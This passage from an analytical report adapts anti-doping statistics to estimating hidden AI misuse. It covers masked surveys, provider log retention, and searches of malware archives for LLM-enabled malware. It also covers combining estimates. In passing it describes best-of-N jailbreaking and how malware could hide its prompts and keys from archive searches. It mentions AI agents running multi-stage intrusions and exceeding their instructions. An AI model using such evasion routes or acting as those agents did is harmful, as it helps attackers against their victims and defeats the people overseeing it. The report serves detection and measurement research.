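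*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) found almost three times as much AI-assisted cheating in Vietnam with a list experiment as with a direct question. Igor Chirikov and colleagues ran the largest study, surveying more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 American research universities in spring 2024. In an interview with Kapoor of UC Berkeley, Chirikov says an indirect method found that at least 9% of the students who used AI had used it to cheat. The rate was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly ones.

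About two-thirds of the students used AI, so 9% of users is about 6% of all students. Chirikov considers the figure conservative, partly because AI use has grown since 2024 and partly because students had to recognise that they had broken the rules. Masking can't help with the second problem, because a student who believes that an AI rewrite counts as editing will say no under any survey design. A survey of people who test websites for weaknesses without clear permission would have the same problem.

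A survey can ask indirect questions without masking the answers. *Academics and Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 214 university teachers who already used AI for work, and inferred their attitudes from separate questions on topics such as their AI skills and willingness to share prompts. This may reduce the pressure to give respectable answers. But the survey included only AI users, so it can't show what share of academics use AI, secretly or otherwise.

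Scientists would be a good population for testing masked surveys of AI use because, unlike most groups, they publish papers that allow a separate estimate. Researchers could survey scientists who recently published biomedical papers about undeclared AI help and compare the answers with the share of such papers that show a chatbot's vocabulary but declare no AI use. If the vocabulary estimate were 60% and the masked survey's 20%, at least one method would be badly wrong.

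### Why rare behaviour defeats the method

Cheating and doping are common enough to measure with surveys that mask individual answers. Serious AI misuse is probably much rarer in any population that researchers can list, so the random error added by masking would be far larger than the rate they are trying to measure.

Suppose 1% of a population misuses AI, and researchers use the Daegu design. About 16.5% of respondents will say yes to the birthday question and only 0.7% will be misusers saying yes to the sensitive one. To get a standard error of half a percentage point, the researchers need

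n = 0.171 × 0.829 / (0.005² × 0.671²)

or about 12,600 people. Even then, the 95% interval would run from almost zero to 2%. The table compares this with other designs, assuming that everyone follows the instructions.

| Design, for a true rate of 1% | Respondents needed |
|---|---|
| Direct question, answered truthfully | about 400 |
| Unrelated question, p = 0.9 | about 2,700 |
| Unrelated question, p = 0.671 | about 12,600 |
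| Warner's design, p = 0.671 | about 76,000 |
| List experiment with four 50/50 statements | about 160,000 |

Harmless statements that vary less from person to person would improve the list experiment. The easiest way to improve the unrelated question method is to raise p, but that weakens the protection for respondents. When p is 0.671, someone who says yes has about a 5% chance of being a misuser. Raising p to 0.9 increases that chance to 16%, which might be enough for an employer or the police to take an interest.

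The two surveys in 2011 cost about $155,000 for 2,167 athletes. At the same cost per person, surveying 12,600 people would cost about $900,000. If the true rate were 0.1%, a standard error of 0.05 percentage points would require more than 1.2 million respondents.

Money can buy a larger sample, but it can't remove the effect of careless answers. If a share c of respondents answer at random, the unrelated question with a 50% neutral rate gives on average

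estimate = (1 − c) × π + c × 0.5

If 5% of respondents answer at random, a true rate of 1% produces an estimate of about 3.5% (0.95% + 2.5%), and a population with no misusers produces one of 2.5%. The same amount of random answering would hardly have mattered at Daegu, because the estimate there was already near 50%. If 5% of respondents instead always say no, a true rate of 1% produces an estimate of about −0.3%.

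These errors are small by the standards of the doping studies. If 28.8% of people ignored the instructions and all of them answered at random, the method would report a rate of 14.4% in a population where nobody did anything wrong. The pooled estimate for competitive athletes is almost exactly the same. The match is probably a coincidence, since many noncompliant athletes presumably say no to protect themselves, and several of the studies used other designs. But the calculation shows that a finding of 5% or even 10% for AI misuse would mean little unless the researchers had also measured carelessness in the same survey.

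### Whom to ask

A masked survey protects the people who answer it, but it doesn't correct for those who refuse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are misusers, and 60% of the innocent but only 20% of the misusers take part. Even if everyone who takes part is honest, the measured rate will be 3.6% instead of 10%. At Daegu only 6.7% refused, because researchers with tablets approached athletes in the village where they lived and ate, but fraudsters don't gather in one place where researchers could do the same.

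An AI provider could survey its own customers, since it has a list of accounts. But skilled misusers would have no reason to trust the provider's own method of hiding individual answers, so they would likely ignore the survey or deny misuse. People with several accounts could also answer several times. If a provider had a million customers and a few hundred misusers, the rate of misuse would be far below 1%, and the result would mostly reflect careless answers.

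Misusers are more common on criminal forums, so rarity would be less of a problem there. But researchers can't tell how many people are behind the usernames, how many saw the survey, or how many answered for fun. A forum survey could suggest which AI tools its members use, but not how common misuse is in any wider population. People working for intelligence services are even harder to reach, and they might commit another crime by answering truthfully.

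Convicted offenders are easy to list through prisons and probation services, but they are the people who got caught. A survey could still ask them about operations they got away with. If convicted fraudsters reported an average of 20 earlier scams each, that would help researchers estimate the chance that a single scam by someone like them is detected. Researchers would still learn little about fraudsters who have never been caught.

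Security professionals can be reached through employers, professional bodies and certification lists. They would be more useful as witnesses than as respondents reporting their own misuse. Many have investigated attacks that their clients kept quiet, and confidentiality agreements give them a good reason to want a masked question. Some may attack systems without permission themselves, but the rate is probably too low for a masked survey to measure, and people who break security measures for a living may take more convincing that the tablet isn't recording them.

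For example, researchers could ask 500 investigators to think of the last attack they handled that involved AI, then use the unrelated-question design to ask whether it had stayed out of all public and official reports. If the estimated share of unreported attacks were 75%, the 95% interval would run from about 69% to 81%. Each reported case would represent roughly three to five that investigators had seen. A sample of 500 is enough because the answer is often yes. The survey would directly improve the estimate of one part of the detection probability, but it would leave out attacks that nobody noticed or recognised as AI-assisted. It would also count an attack more than once if several respondents had worked on it.

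Surveys could also ask investigators about people they know. The British doping study asked athletes how many dopers were in their social networks, and got 3.9% for known dopers and 21.4% for suspected ones. The result therefore depends heavily on whether respondents count people they know to be doping or people they suspect. A skilled AI misuser would presumably tell very few colleagues.

The method is therefore still worth using for students, employees and scientists who hide ordinary AI use, and for professionals who know about unreported cases. Researchers can list the members of each group, and the behaviour is probably common enough for its rate to exceed the error from careless answers. They should include one control question with a known high rate and another with a rate near zero, and give random halves of the sample different odds to estimate noncompliance.

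Researchers should also settle the right to publish before they start. The results of the 2011 surveys took nearly six years to be published because of negotiations between WADA, the athletics federation and the researchers. An AI company or an employer that provides access to its customers or staff would have similar reasons to object to an embarrassing result.

### Asking the victims

Victims are usually easier to survey than offenders. Governments can sample households and businesses from existing registers. These surveys include people who noticed a crime but told nobody, so they can reveal crimes missing from police records, as the Dutch government's ransomware survey did.

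Masking can still help victims report what they would rather hide. A company may not want to reveal that it paid a ransom, and an employee may be ashamed of having fallen for a cloned voice. But masking can't help victims report AI use they don't know about, and a convincing scam email usually looks the same to them whether a person or a model wrote it.

Suppose that 40% of 1,000 fraud cases involved AI. If victims recognise it in a tenth of those cases and wrongly suspect it in 5% of the others, 40 will report AI correctly and 30 incorrectly, for a total of 7% of cases. If news coverage then raises the rate of wrong suspicions to 20%, the total will rise to 16% without any change in what criminals do.

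Investigators could correct for this by examining the evidence in a random sample of the cases. If they established the 10% and 5% rates exactly, they could calculate the true share as (7 − 5) / (10 − 5), or 40%. But if they estimated the rate of wrong suspicions at 6% instead of 5%, the result would drop to 25%. In many cases they would also have nothing to examine, because the only evidence of AI use is on the criminal's computer or in a provider's logs.

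Surveys of victims would do better to ask about things that people can observe. A person can say whether a caller sounded like a particular relative, whether a message contained personal details, or whether the scammer replied within seconds at any hour. A company with the logs can say how long passed between the break-in and the theft. Researchers could compare the answers with those from earlier years, as with any other marker. The survey would then extend the marker to unreported crimes, although it would still miss victims who never discovered the crime.

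## Retesting stored samples and stored AI records

Careful dopers and AI misusers can plan only around the detection methods they know about. Retesting applies better methods, developed later, to samples and records they can no longer change. Of the three methods from sport, it is the most likely to catch individuals who hid their actions well.

### What the Olympic retests found

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) has kept samples from each Games since Athens 2004, as its *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme* explains. Officials carried out about 5,000 tests at London 2012. According to the International Testing Agency's *Re-Analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012*, laboratories later reanalysed 2,727 samples, which led to 73 violations, and the IOC withdrew 31 medals. Most of the cases came from a test, not available in 2012, for long-term metabolites, the breakdown products that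 stay in urine long after an athlete takes a steroid. For Beijing 2008, the IOC (2017) lists 4,800 tests, 1,053 samples selected for reanalysis and 65 cases as of August 2017.

These results erased an apparent decline in positive tests. In statistics from 2013, positives fell from 23 at Athens to 14 at Beijing and 11 at London. Wassong (2026), in *Institutional initiatives of the International Olympic Committee's anti-doping policies*, notes that people took the fall as evidence that doping was under control. Retests then added 60 cases for Beijing and 73 for London. The new totals don't show that doping rose between those two Games either, because laboratories retested more than twice as many samples from London.

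Many of the athletes who passed at first but failed a retest were among the best. *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* cites research on 134 violations that changed medal results at the Summer Olympics from 1968 to 2012. Retests uncovered 57% of them. Of 61 weightlifters caught by retests after Beijing and London, 34 had won medals, presumably in part because testers pay most attention to medallists.

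A retest finds only what the new method looks for. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues' *Analysis of Anti‑Doping Rule Violations That Have Impacted Medal Results* found that 90% of the positives from retests were for steroids. The breakthrough in testing happened to be a steroid test, so this doesn't mean that 90% of dopers took steroids. When laboratories retested Beijing samples in 2009, they found CERA, a drug based on EPO, according to the German Sport University Cologne's *IOC – Retests for Beijing 2008 and London 2012*. In 2017 the IOC still listed blood transfusions among what a future test might detect, so an athlete who had relied on them in London could well have passed both the original test and the retest.

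Retests of samples chosen by risk also can't measure the share of athletes who doped. Officials selected the London samples by sport, country and intelligence from investigations, and more than 500 of the reanalyses were part of the inquiry into Russian doping. By November 2017, they had selected 584 samples outside that inquiry and found 44 cases, or 7.5%. The final count was 73 cases from 2,727 samples, or 2.7%. If that total includes the earlier samples, the rate for the rest was about 1.4%. The rate fell as officials worked through less suspicious samples.

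Timing matters too, because each test uses up urine. The IOC preferred to keep its London samples until near the end of the storage period unless it had a good reason to test sooner. That period was eight years, and the IOC raised it to ten after Rio 2016. The extra time is useful, since the retests that Kolliari-Turner and colleagues studied took 6.8 years on average.

### What counts as a stored sample for AI

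Analysing a digital record doesn't use it up, so researchers could run every new detector on the same conversation. But most providers don't keep their records for nearly as long as labs keep urine samples.

By default, Anthropic deletes the inputs and outputs of its API (the interface other software uses to call a model) within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*. If its filters flag a conversation as a violation, Anthropic can keep the text for up to two years and the filters' scores for up to seven. OpenAI keeps its API abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if the company reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people.

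These rules are almost the reverse of the IOC's. The Olympic retests were worth doing because the IOC had kept samples that passed. A provider that keeps flagged conversations for two years but deletes unflagged ones after a month loses the records that a similar retest would need. The Olympic retests took more than 80 times as long as the 30 days that an ordinary API conversation is kept. The seven-year scores don't solve this, because a new detector needs the text, and the scores cover only conversations that an old filter flagged.

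Consumer chats can be stored for longer, though mainly when the user has nothing to hide. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, people who use Claude directly can delete a conversation at any time, and Anthropic removes it from its systems within 30 days. If users allow the company to train on their chats, it may keep them for up to five years in a form that doesn't identify them. A careful misuser would delete the chats and refuse to allow training on them. Removing identities also makes it harder to connect several harmless-looking conversations to one person.

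Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't keep their conversations. At OpenAI, customers need the company's approval for this. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a given model to investigate or prevent severe risks, but it promises to give written notice first, which would warn a customer who is the suspect.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring at least 30 days' data retention for its strongest models, even for customers with zero-retention contracts. Anthropic argues in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get through. The rule now applies to six models, up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but a temporary exception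 described in Anthropic's *Covered Models* lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention for internal work.

A thirty-day retention period may be long enough to catch an attack in progress, but it is too short for retesting records with a method invented years later. Researchers who want old records will often have to look outside the AI providers, for example in archives of malicious software. VirusTotal, which scans suspicious files that people upload, has one of the largest of these archives.

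| Record | Who holds it | How long it lasts | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API conversations | Anthropic, OpenAI | Up to 30 days by default | They disappear before a new method exists |
| Conversations under zero retention | The customer, if anyone | The customer decides | The provider has nothing to retest |
| Conversations flagged by Anthropic | Anthropic | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | An old filter chose them |
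| Consumer chats with Claude | Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, plus up to 30 days | Careful users delete them |
| Malware files | VirusTotal, security companies | Each holder decides | Somebody had to find and share the file |
| Disk images from old intrusions | Victims, investigators, police | Usually set by contracts, company policy or the needs of a case | Owners rarely share them |
| Posts and emails | Platforms, recipients, researchers | Set by platform rules and each holder | Platforms and users delete them |
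| Private use of open-weight models | The misuser | As long as the misuser wants | No provider ever had a record |

After a break-in, investigators often make a disk image, a complete copy of a computer's storage. It is one of the few records that could contain evidence of a privately run model, if the attackers ran the model on the victim's machines, as UNC6508 did. Nobody made these images with AI in mind, so the choice of what to keep didn't depend on whether anyone suspected AI.

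Researchers already have good archives of text. The studies of scientific abstracts and malicious emails were in effect retests, because they applied new methods to existing text.

### Searches of malware archives

In September 2025, researchers at the security company SentinelOne presented the clearest retest for AI misuse so far, a search of a year's worth of files on VirusTotal. A program that calls a commercial model usually has to carry an access key for the provider, and some providers' keys have a recognisable pattern. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* reports that the search found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. The researchers also looked for prompts inside programs and had a language model judge whether each one seemed malicious.

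The researchers found several programs that nobody had recognised as using AI. One was MalTerminal, which asks OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control. It may be the earliest known malware with a language model built in. But most of the 7,000 files were harmless programs whose developers had accidentally left a key inside, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. MalTerminal may not be a case of misuse either. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone used it in a real attack, and says it could have been a demonstration or a tool for authorised testing.

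PromptLock is a stronger example of why hits shouldn't be counted as crimes. The security company ESET publicly identified it as ransomware that used a language model, but *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) explains that it was a prototype named Ransomware 3.0. Searching for keys isn't enough either, because PromptLock, according to SonicWall, used one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which doesn't require a key from OpenAI. A search for prompts could find it, because its prompts were written into the program.

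An attacker who understood both searches could avoid them by having the malware fetch its prompts from a server and send its requests through that server, so that the file contained neither prompts nor keys. The searches would still find careless attackers and those who wrote their malware before anyone thought of looking. Retesting is useful because of this second group, who can change their next program but can't remove the old one from VirusTotal.

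An archive can also help investigators find earlier uses of a technique they have just discovered. Researchers at the security company Acronis searched VirusTotal's stored image files for court-related words and hidden links, and uncovered a campaign against organisations in Colombia, VirusTotal reports. A provider that discovered a new technique on 1 December could search its logs in the same way, but most of its unflagged API conversations from before November would already be gone. An API key from an old malware file might still help, because the provider could match it to any account and payment records it had kept.

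### Why rare misuse overwhelms the detector

Malware archives are at least full of suspicious files, whereas a provider's logs consist almost entirely of innocent conversations.

Suppose a provider has stored 100 million conversations, of which 100 are malicious, and runs a new detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. The detector will flag 90 of the malicious conversations and about 100,000 of the innocent ones, so about one flag in 1,100 will be correct. At five minutes per flag, checking them all would take one person more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

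A second detector with the same accuracy, applied only to the flagged conversations, would leave 81 malicious and about 100 innocent conversations flagged if the two detectors made their mistakes independently. They probably wouldn't, because both would tend to flag authorised security testers.

If the aim is to estimate a rate, it might seem possible to skip the checking and simply subtract the expected false flags. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

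true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The same arithmetic gave 62% in the example of AI-written spam. Here the detector flags 0.1000899% of conversations, so the estimate is

(0.001000899 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.000001

or 100 in 100 million, which is correct. But the formula works only if the analyst knows the specificity almost perfectly. Suppose the analyst believes that it is 99.901% instead of 99.9%, an error of 0.001 percentage points. The estimate becomes about 1,212 malicious conversations. If the analyst errs by the same amount in the other direction, it becomes about −1,012. Either way, the tiny error shifts the estimate by about eleven times the true rate.

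Measuring the specificity more precisely wouldn't make the method workable. The provider would have to run the detector on about 1.2 billion conversations that it knew to be innocent, twelve times as many as it has stored, to reduce the standard error from uncertainty about the specificity alone to the size of the true rate.

Mistakes about sensitivity distort the estimate less in this example. An analyst who thought the detector caught 45% of malicious conversations, when it caught 90%, would estimate 200 of them instead of 100. But the detector's sensitivity to skilled misusers could be close to zero, and then it would miss nearly all of them however well the analyst knew its specificity.

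The email study could use this correction because AI wrote about half of the spam, and an error of 0.001 percentage points would make no noticeable difference to a true rate of 50%. For behaviour as rare as serious misuse, people have to check the flags, and they also have to be extremely accurate. If reviewers wrongly confirmed one in 1,000 of the 100,000 false flags, they would add 100 false cases to the 90 real ones.

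### A workable retest

A retest could support an estimate only if the provider began saving records years before the new detector existed. The provider would set aside a random sample of accounts as the records came in, whether or not a filter had flagged them, and keep it for several years. It should sample whole accounts rather than single conversations because misuse often spreads across several conversations. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect.

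Suppose a service has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to misusers, and the provider keeps the records of 50,000 accounts chosen at random. The sample should include about 50 misusers. If a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 45 of them and reviewers confirm all 45, the estimate for the whole service is 1,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 700 to 1,300.

The provider could also keep extra accounts that look risky, as long as it knows each account's chance of being kept. For example, it might keep every account that a filter finds suspicious and a random one in 50 of the others, then count each misuser among the others as 50. Officials could have used the London retests to estimate how common steroid use was among the tested athletes if they had added a few hundred samples drawn at random from those they considered low-risk. A random sample can miss misuse that is extremely rare.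 If 100 in 100 million conversations are malicious, a random sample of one million will contain one malicious conversation on average and has a 37% chance of containing none.

Researchers should fix the detector's version, its threshold and the instructions to reviewers before running it. Otherwise, they may be tempted to adjust them until the result looks plausible. If the detector is a language model, they should keep a copy, since its maker may update or withdraw it.

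Running the same frozen detector on samples from different years also helps separate changes in misuse from changes in detection. Suppose a provider's 2025 filter found 20 misusers in that year's sample. Its better 2026 filter finds 60 in a sample of the same size from 2026, and 50 in the stored 2025 sample. The number of misusers found triples if each year's own filter is used, but rises only 20% if the 2026 filter is used for both years. The true increase could be larger than 20%, because misusers in 2026 may have learned to avoid the new filter, while those in 2025 couldn't have known about it.

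The provider can measure sensitivity by mixing planted operations into the sample, as in the tests described earlier. To check specificity, it needs records that are almost certainly clean. The email researchers used messages from before ChatGPT. An AI provider has no conversations from before AI, but it could use conversations from before a particular kind of misuse was practical. The *AI Hacking Incidents* ledger contains no case from 2023 or 2024 in which AI carried out attack work itself, so a detector that looks for AI agents running whole intrusions should find hardly any in logs from 2023.

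Such old conversations make an imperfect control, even if the provider still has them. They were probably shorter and involved simpler programming, so the detector would have fewer chances to make a mistake. Its measured specificity would be higher than its specificity on recent conversations, and a correction based on that measurement would overstate current misuse. A provider could start building a better control by storing conversations from its own staff and from customers who agree to take part, including security testers with written permission for their work.

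Finally, people should review every flagged account, along with some controls and a random sample of accounts that the detector did not flag. Reviewers shouldn't know which group an account came from, what year it dates from or whether the provider has since banned it. Two reviewers should judge each account independently, much as the experts who assess a blood passport do, and a third can settle disagreements. They will still be unsure about some accounts, because a prototype like PromptLock can look exactly like a crime. The researchers should report those accounts separately instead of forcing them into a category.

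### Privacy

A retest exposes the conversations of many innocent people for each misuser it finds. In the example with 100 million conversations, reviewers would read about 1,100 innocent conversations for every malicious one, and some of the innocent ones could be about an illness or a legal dispute. If a company sets up an archive for research, a court, a government or new managers could also later use it for something else.

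Thieves could also want stored AI records. In late November 2026, HD Moore of the security company Dragos published the results of sending nearly two million prompts through AI services, each with a unique secret planted in it. Each secret appeared in only one request, so any later use of it showed which route had leaked it. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that at least three AI providers had suffered breaches they didn't know about until the researchers told them. One AI lab pulled the planted links from roughly two-thirds of the prompts flagged for zero retention. The study shows that a privacy setting may bind only the first company that handles a prompt. It doesn't show that a company with a direct zero-retention contract gets less than it was promised, because the requests studied often passed through several intermediaries. McDaniel's employer also sells tools that keep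 secrets out of prompts, so it benefits from alarming findings.

Longer retention could also reduce the number of records. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that companies are looking at open models because they want guaranteed control of their data. If customers switch to privately run models, their conversations won't be available for future retests.

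The argument for keeping some records is that misuse can span many requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which one AI agent handed tasks to others and kept stolen passwords between sessions. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic predicted that its 30-day rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, but called the rule essential for detecting such attacks.

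Both companies have since tried to detect these patterns without letting their staff read the conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing. The conversations stay on the customer's infrastructure or, in a version OpenAI was developing, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across the conversations and send OpenAI only the category and severity of a problem. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more.

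Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September and opened it to customers as a public beta in November. Software examines a rolling window of conversations kept in the customer's own cloud storage. It sends alerts, which contain no prompts or responses, to the customer's security team. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that many companies, especially in regulated industries, wanted their own people to review any flags.

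These systems are well suited to finding a stolen key or an agent that has exceeded its instructions. They are less useful against an organisation that is itself misusing the AI, because it would hold the evidence and, in Anthropic's system, also receive the alert. They also make a retest harder to organise, because each customer would have to keep its records for years and review its own flags, and customers might define a confirmed case differently.

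Providers could still get a usable total from customers who cooperated. They could send each one the same frozen detector and the same instructions for reviewers, and ask only for the number of confirmed cases. To protect individual customers, each could add a random number, positive or negative, before reporting. If 400 customers took part and the random numbers typically changed each count by about 2, the errors would largely cancel, and the total would be within about 80 of the truth 95% of the time. That would be accurate enough for a total of 1,000 but useless for a total of 10. Masked surveys have the same problem with rare behaviour.

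For accounts without special contracts, keeping a small sample for a long time may intrude less on privacy overall than the present rules do. Keeping one account in 1,000 for ten years means storing an average of less than four days of data per account, compared with 30 days when everyone's conversations are kept for 30 days. On a service with 100 million accounts, the sample would contain 100,000, twice as many as in the example above. The people in it would give up far more privacy than everyone else, so it would be fair to ask their permission. But misusers could then refuse, and skilled misusers would have the most reason to do so.

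## Combining the estimates and reporting them

Each method covers different people and fails in different ways, so an estimate of skilled AI misuse should use more than one. Doping at the 2011 athletics championships in Daegu is a useful example, because researchers have four kinds of evidence about it.

| Method | Whom it covered | What it measured | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug tests | 440 tested athletes | Banned substances still detectable in a sample | 0.5% (0.1–1.6%) |
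| Blood markers | 569 endurance athletes | Blood doping recent enough to change the blood | 18% (14–22%) |
| Survey with counted statements | 1,203 athletes from all events | Any knowing doping in the past 12 months | 21.2% (10–33%) |
| Survey with an unrelated question | 1,202 of the same athletes | Any knowing doping in the past 12 months | 43.6% (39–48%), or about 30% without the fastest half |

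### Why the four figures differ

Much of the spread comes from differences in who was covered and what counted as doping. Endurance athletes made up 31% of those who gave blood at Daegu. If 18% of them were blood doping and there was no other doping, the overall rate would be under 6%. For it to reach 21.2%, about 23% of the other athletes, such as sprinters, jumpers and throwers, would also have to be doping, and for it to reach 43.6%, about 55% of them would.

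The result also depends on the period each estimate covers. If only half of the endurance athletes who had blood doped in the past year still had abnormal blood at Daegu, the yearly rate among endurance athletes would be 36%. The two survey figures would then imply that 14% or 47% of the other athletes had doped.

The blood results are therefore compatible with either survey. Petróczi and colleagues say that the 18% "aligns well" with their 21.2%, but this is weak support, because the 18% covers only one kind of doping in a third of the athletes, while the 21.2% covers every kind in all of them.

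The two surveys, however, give conflicting estimates. Both covered the same athletes, question and 12-month period, but their intervals don't overlap. Dropping the fastest half of the answers lowers the higher estimate to 30%, which is inside the other survey's interval. Ulrich and colleagues' miscounting model raises the lower estimate to 36.7%, or to 48.9% if athletes overlooked the doping statement as often as the others. The choice of assumption changes the result by more than sampling error does.

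Birthdays could explain part of the gap. Petróczi and colleagues note that many births in parts of Africa and Asia go unrecorded, and that officials often enter 1 January on forms instead. Anyone who thought of a person with that birthday would have received the harmless question and answered yes. If 10% of the athletes thought of such a person, the true doping rate would be about 35% rather than the estimated 43.6%.

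When two estimates disagree, Petróczi and colleagues recommend a third measurement. They had one for food supplements: of 653 forms that athletes filled in when they gave samples, about 37% listed supplements taken in the previous few days. This is further evidence against the count survey's estimate of 8.6% for a whole year. Nothing comparable exists for doping, because neither the blood markers nor the drug tests measure what the surveys asked about.

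### A procedure for AI misuse

The four Daegu estimates average a plausible 20.8%, but that figure doesn't correspond to any group of athletes or definition of doping. Analysts who combine estimates of AI misuse should first decide on the unit, population and period. They should then list each estimate with the population it actually covers, the assumption it most depends on, and whether it is probably too high or too low.

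Anyone combining estimates also needs to check which ones share data. In their 2026 review of 52 publications on masked doping surveys, Petróczi and colleagues found ten that belonged to three sets of shared or re-analysed data. Counting them as ten separate confirmations would greatly overstate the evidence. The same could happen with AI misuse. A public list such as *AI Hacking Incidents* takes many of its cases from providers' reports, so a trend that appears in both the list and the reports should count as one piece of evidence.

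The next step is to leave out each method in turn and see which conclusions still hold. The final result should be a range, because people may be tempted to apply a single multiplier, such as "four hidden cases for every known one", to other years, countries and kinds of misuser.

### An invented case

Suppose a government wants to know how many computer intrusions in its country involved AI in 2026. Its analysts estimate from a survey of businesses that companies noticed 1,000 intrusions that year, and they use these as their population. They count an intrusion as involving AI if the attacker used AI for any part of it. Public and official reports contain 40 such cases.

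Security companies have timed 400 of the 1,000 intrusions. The intruder took data within an hour in 56 of these (14%), compared with 2% before AI. A masked survey of investigators suggests that 75% of the AI-assisted attacks they handled never appeared in any report. Investigators also stored disk images from a random sample of 200 of the intrusions, and a new method finds traces of AI in 6 of them.

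| Source | AI-assisted intrusions | Main assumption | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 40 | Reports identify AI correctly | Much too low |
| Marker excess | At least 120 (90–160) | Only AI made intruders faster | Too low if many AI users are slow, too high if better logs or ordinary scripts explain part of the excess |
| Survey of investigators | 160 (130–210) | Investigators recognise AI | Too low |
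| Retest of disk images | 30 (11–64) | The new method finds every trace | Too low |

The retest seems to contradict the marker because even the top of its range is below 90, but it may have missed most real cases. Before seeing any results, the analysts had testers carry out 40 AI-assisted intrusions on practice networks, and the new method found traces in only 10. If it also finds a quarter of the real cases, the retest estimate rises from 30 to 120, with a range of roughly 50 to 300 after accounting for chance in both samples. If the analysts had run these tests only after getting an awkward result, readers could reasonably suspect them of looking for a correction that would remove the conflict.

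The record contains less than half of the AI-assisted intrusions, and this conclusion holds if any one method is left out. The survey gives at least 130 intrusions without help from the marker. If the survey is left out, the marker still gives at least 90, and the retest's best estimate is 120. Only the survey supports the more precise claim that the record contains a quarter of the intrusions.

Inputs that the estimates share should be treated the same way as methods. The marker and the retest both produce a percentage, which the analysts multiply by 1,000, the number of intrusions they take companies to have noticed. If companies noticed only 700, both estimates should be about 85, but comparing them would not reveal the mistake because both use the same wrong number.

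There is much less evidence about skilled attackers. Suppose that 2 of the 40 recorded intrusions, and 3 of the 6 that the retest found, came from attackers who used separate infrastructure for each target. Three in 200 would mean 15 in 1,000, with a range of 3 to 43, before any correction for missed traces. Without the retest, the analysts would have just the 2 known cases and no evidence that the record is missing skilled attackers.

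They could fairly report that roughly 50 to 300 of the 1,000 intrusions involved AI and that the record probably contains less than half of these. They could add that the retest points to about 15 or more by skilled attackers but gives no basis for a maximum. Multiplying the 2 recorded cases by the survey's factor of four would give 8, but that assumes skilled attackers get reported as often as clumsy ones. None of these figures includes intrusions that nobody noticed.

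### What to publish with an estimate

Studies of doping often leave out information that readers need. In *Doping prevalence in competitive sport*, Gleaves, Petróczi and colleagues reviewed the evidence for a WADA working group and found that only 19 of 88 survey studies gave a clear time frame, while 32 gave none. They also show how much the rate depends on what is counted. In 2017 the US Anti-Doping Agency analysed 9,820 samples from 3,576 athletes. Laboratories found banned substances in 136 samples, or 1.4%, but some athletes had medical permission and only 67 cases became rule violations. That is 0.7% of samples or, if each case involved a different athlete, 1.9% of athletes.

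Gleaves and colleagues recommend defining the behaviour and the period, and giving results both with and without any adjustment for noncompliance. An estimate of AI misuse should come with similar information:

- the unit, population and period, and the definitions of AI use and skill
- the source of the data, and any other published estimate that uses the same data
- the raw count, followed by each correction and the assumption behind it
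- the range, and the direction of any errors that the range leaves out
- the version of any detector, and its results on planted tests
- who paid for the work, who controlled access to the data and who could have stopped publication.

Later writers can misread a figure when such details are missing. Ulrich and colleagues complain that a Dutch paper described the lower 2011 estimates as a re-analysis of the data behind the higher ones, although the lower estimates came from a separate survey. *Health and Performance Challenges in the Era of Human Enhancement* cites very high blood-doping estimates for some countries and dates that research to after the launch of the Athlete Biological Passport in 2009. The study was published in 2011, but its samples dated from 2001 to 2009, so they provide almost no evidence about doping under the passport.

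Petróczi and colleagues found that doping studies with dramatic estimates attract more citations and press coverage, and they warn against assuming that a higher figure is closer to the truth. The Enhanced Games, a competition that allows banned drugs, has used the supposedly high rate of doping in its advertising. A company selling protection against AI attacks would have a similar reason to quote only the top of a range.

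### Could any result show that skilled misuse is rare?

Claims about undetected actors can easily become impossible to refute, for example when an analyst reads a rise in reported cases as growing misuse and a fall as better hiding. Faiss and colleagues found almost no blood doping in some countries whose athletes had tested positive, and suggested that strict testing there might be catching the few who dope. They may be right, but anyone who treats positive tests as a sign of good policing in one country and a lack of them as a sign of concealment in another can explain every possible result.

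Analysts can also rule out a low estimate unintentionally. Petróczi and colleagues had good reason to doubt the model in which nobody at the Pan-Arab Games had doped, but analysts who discard every result near zero could never find that doping was rare.

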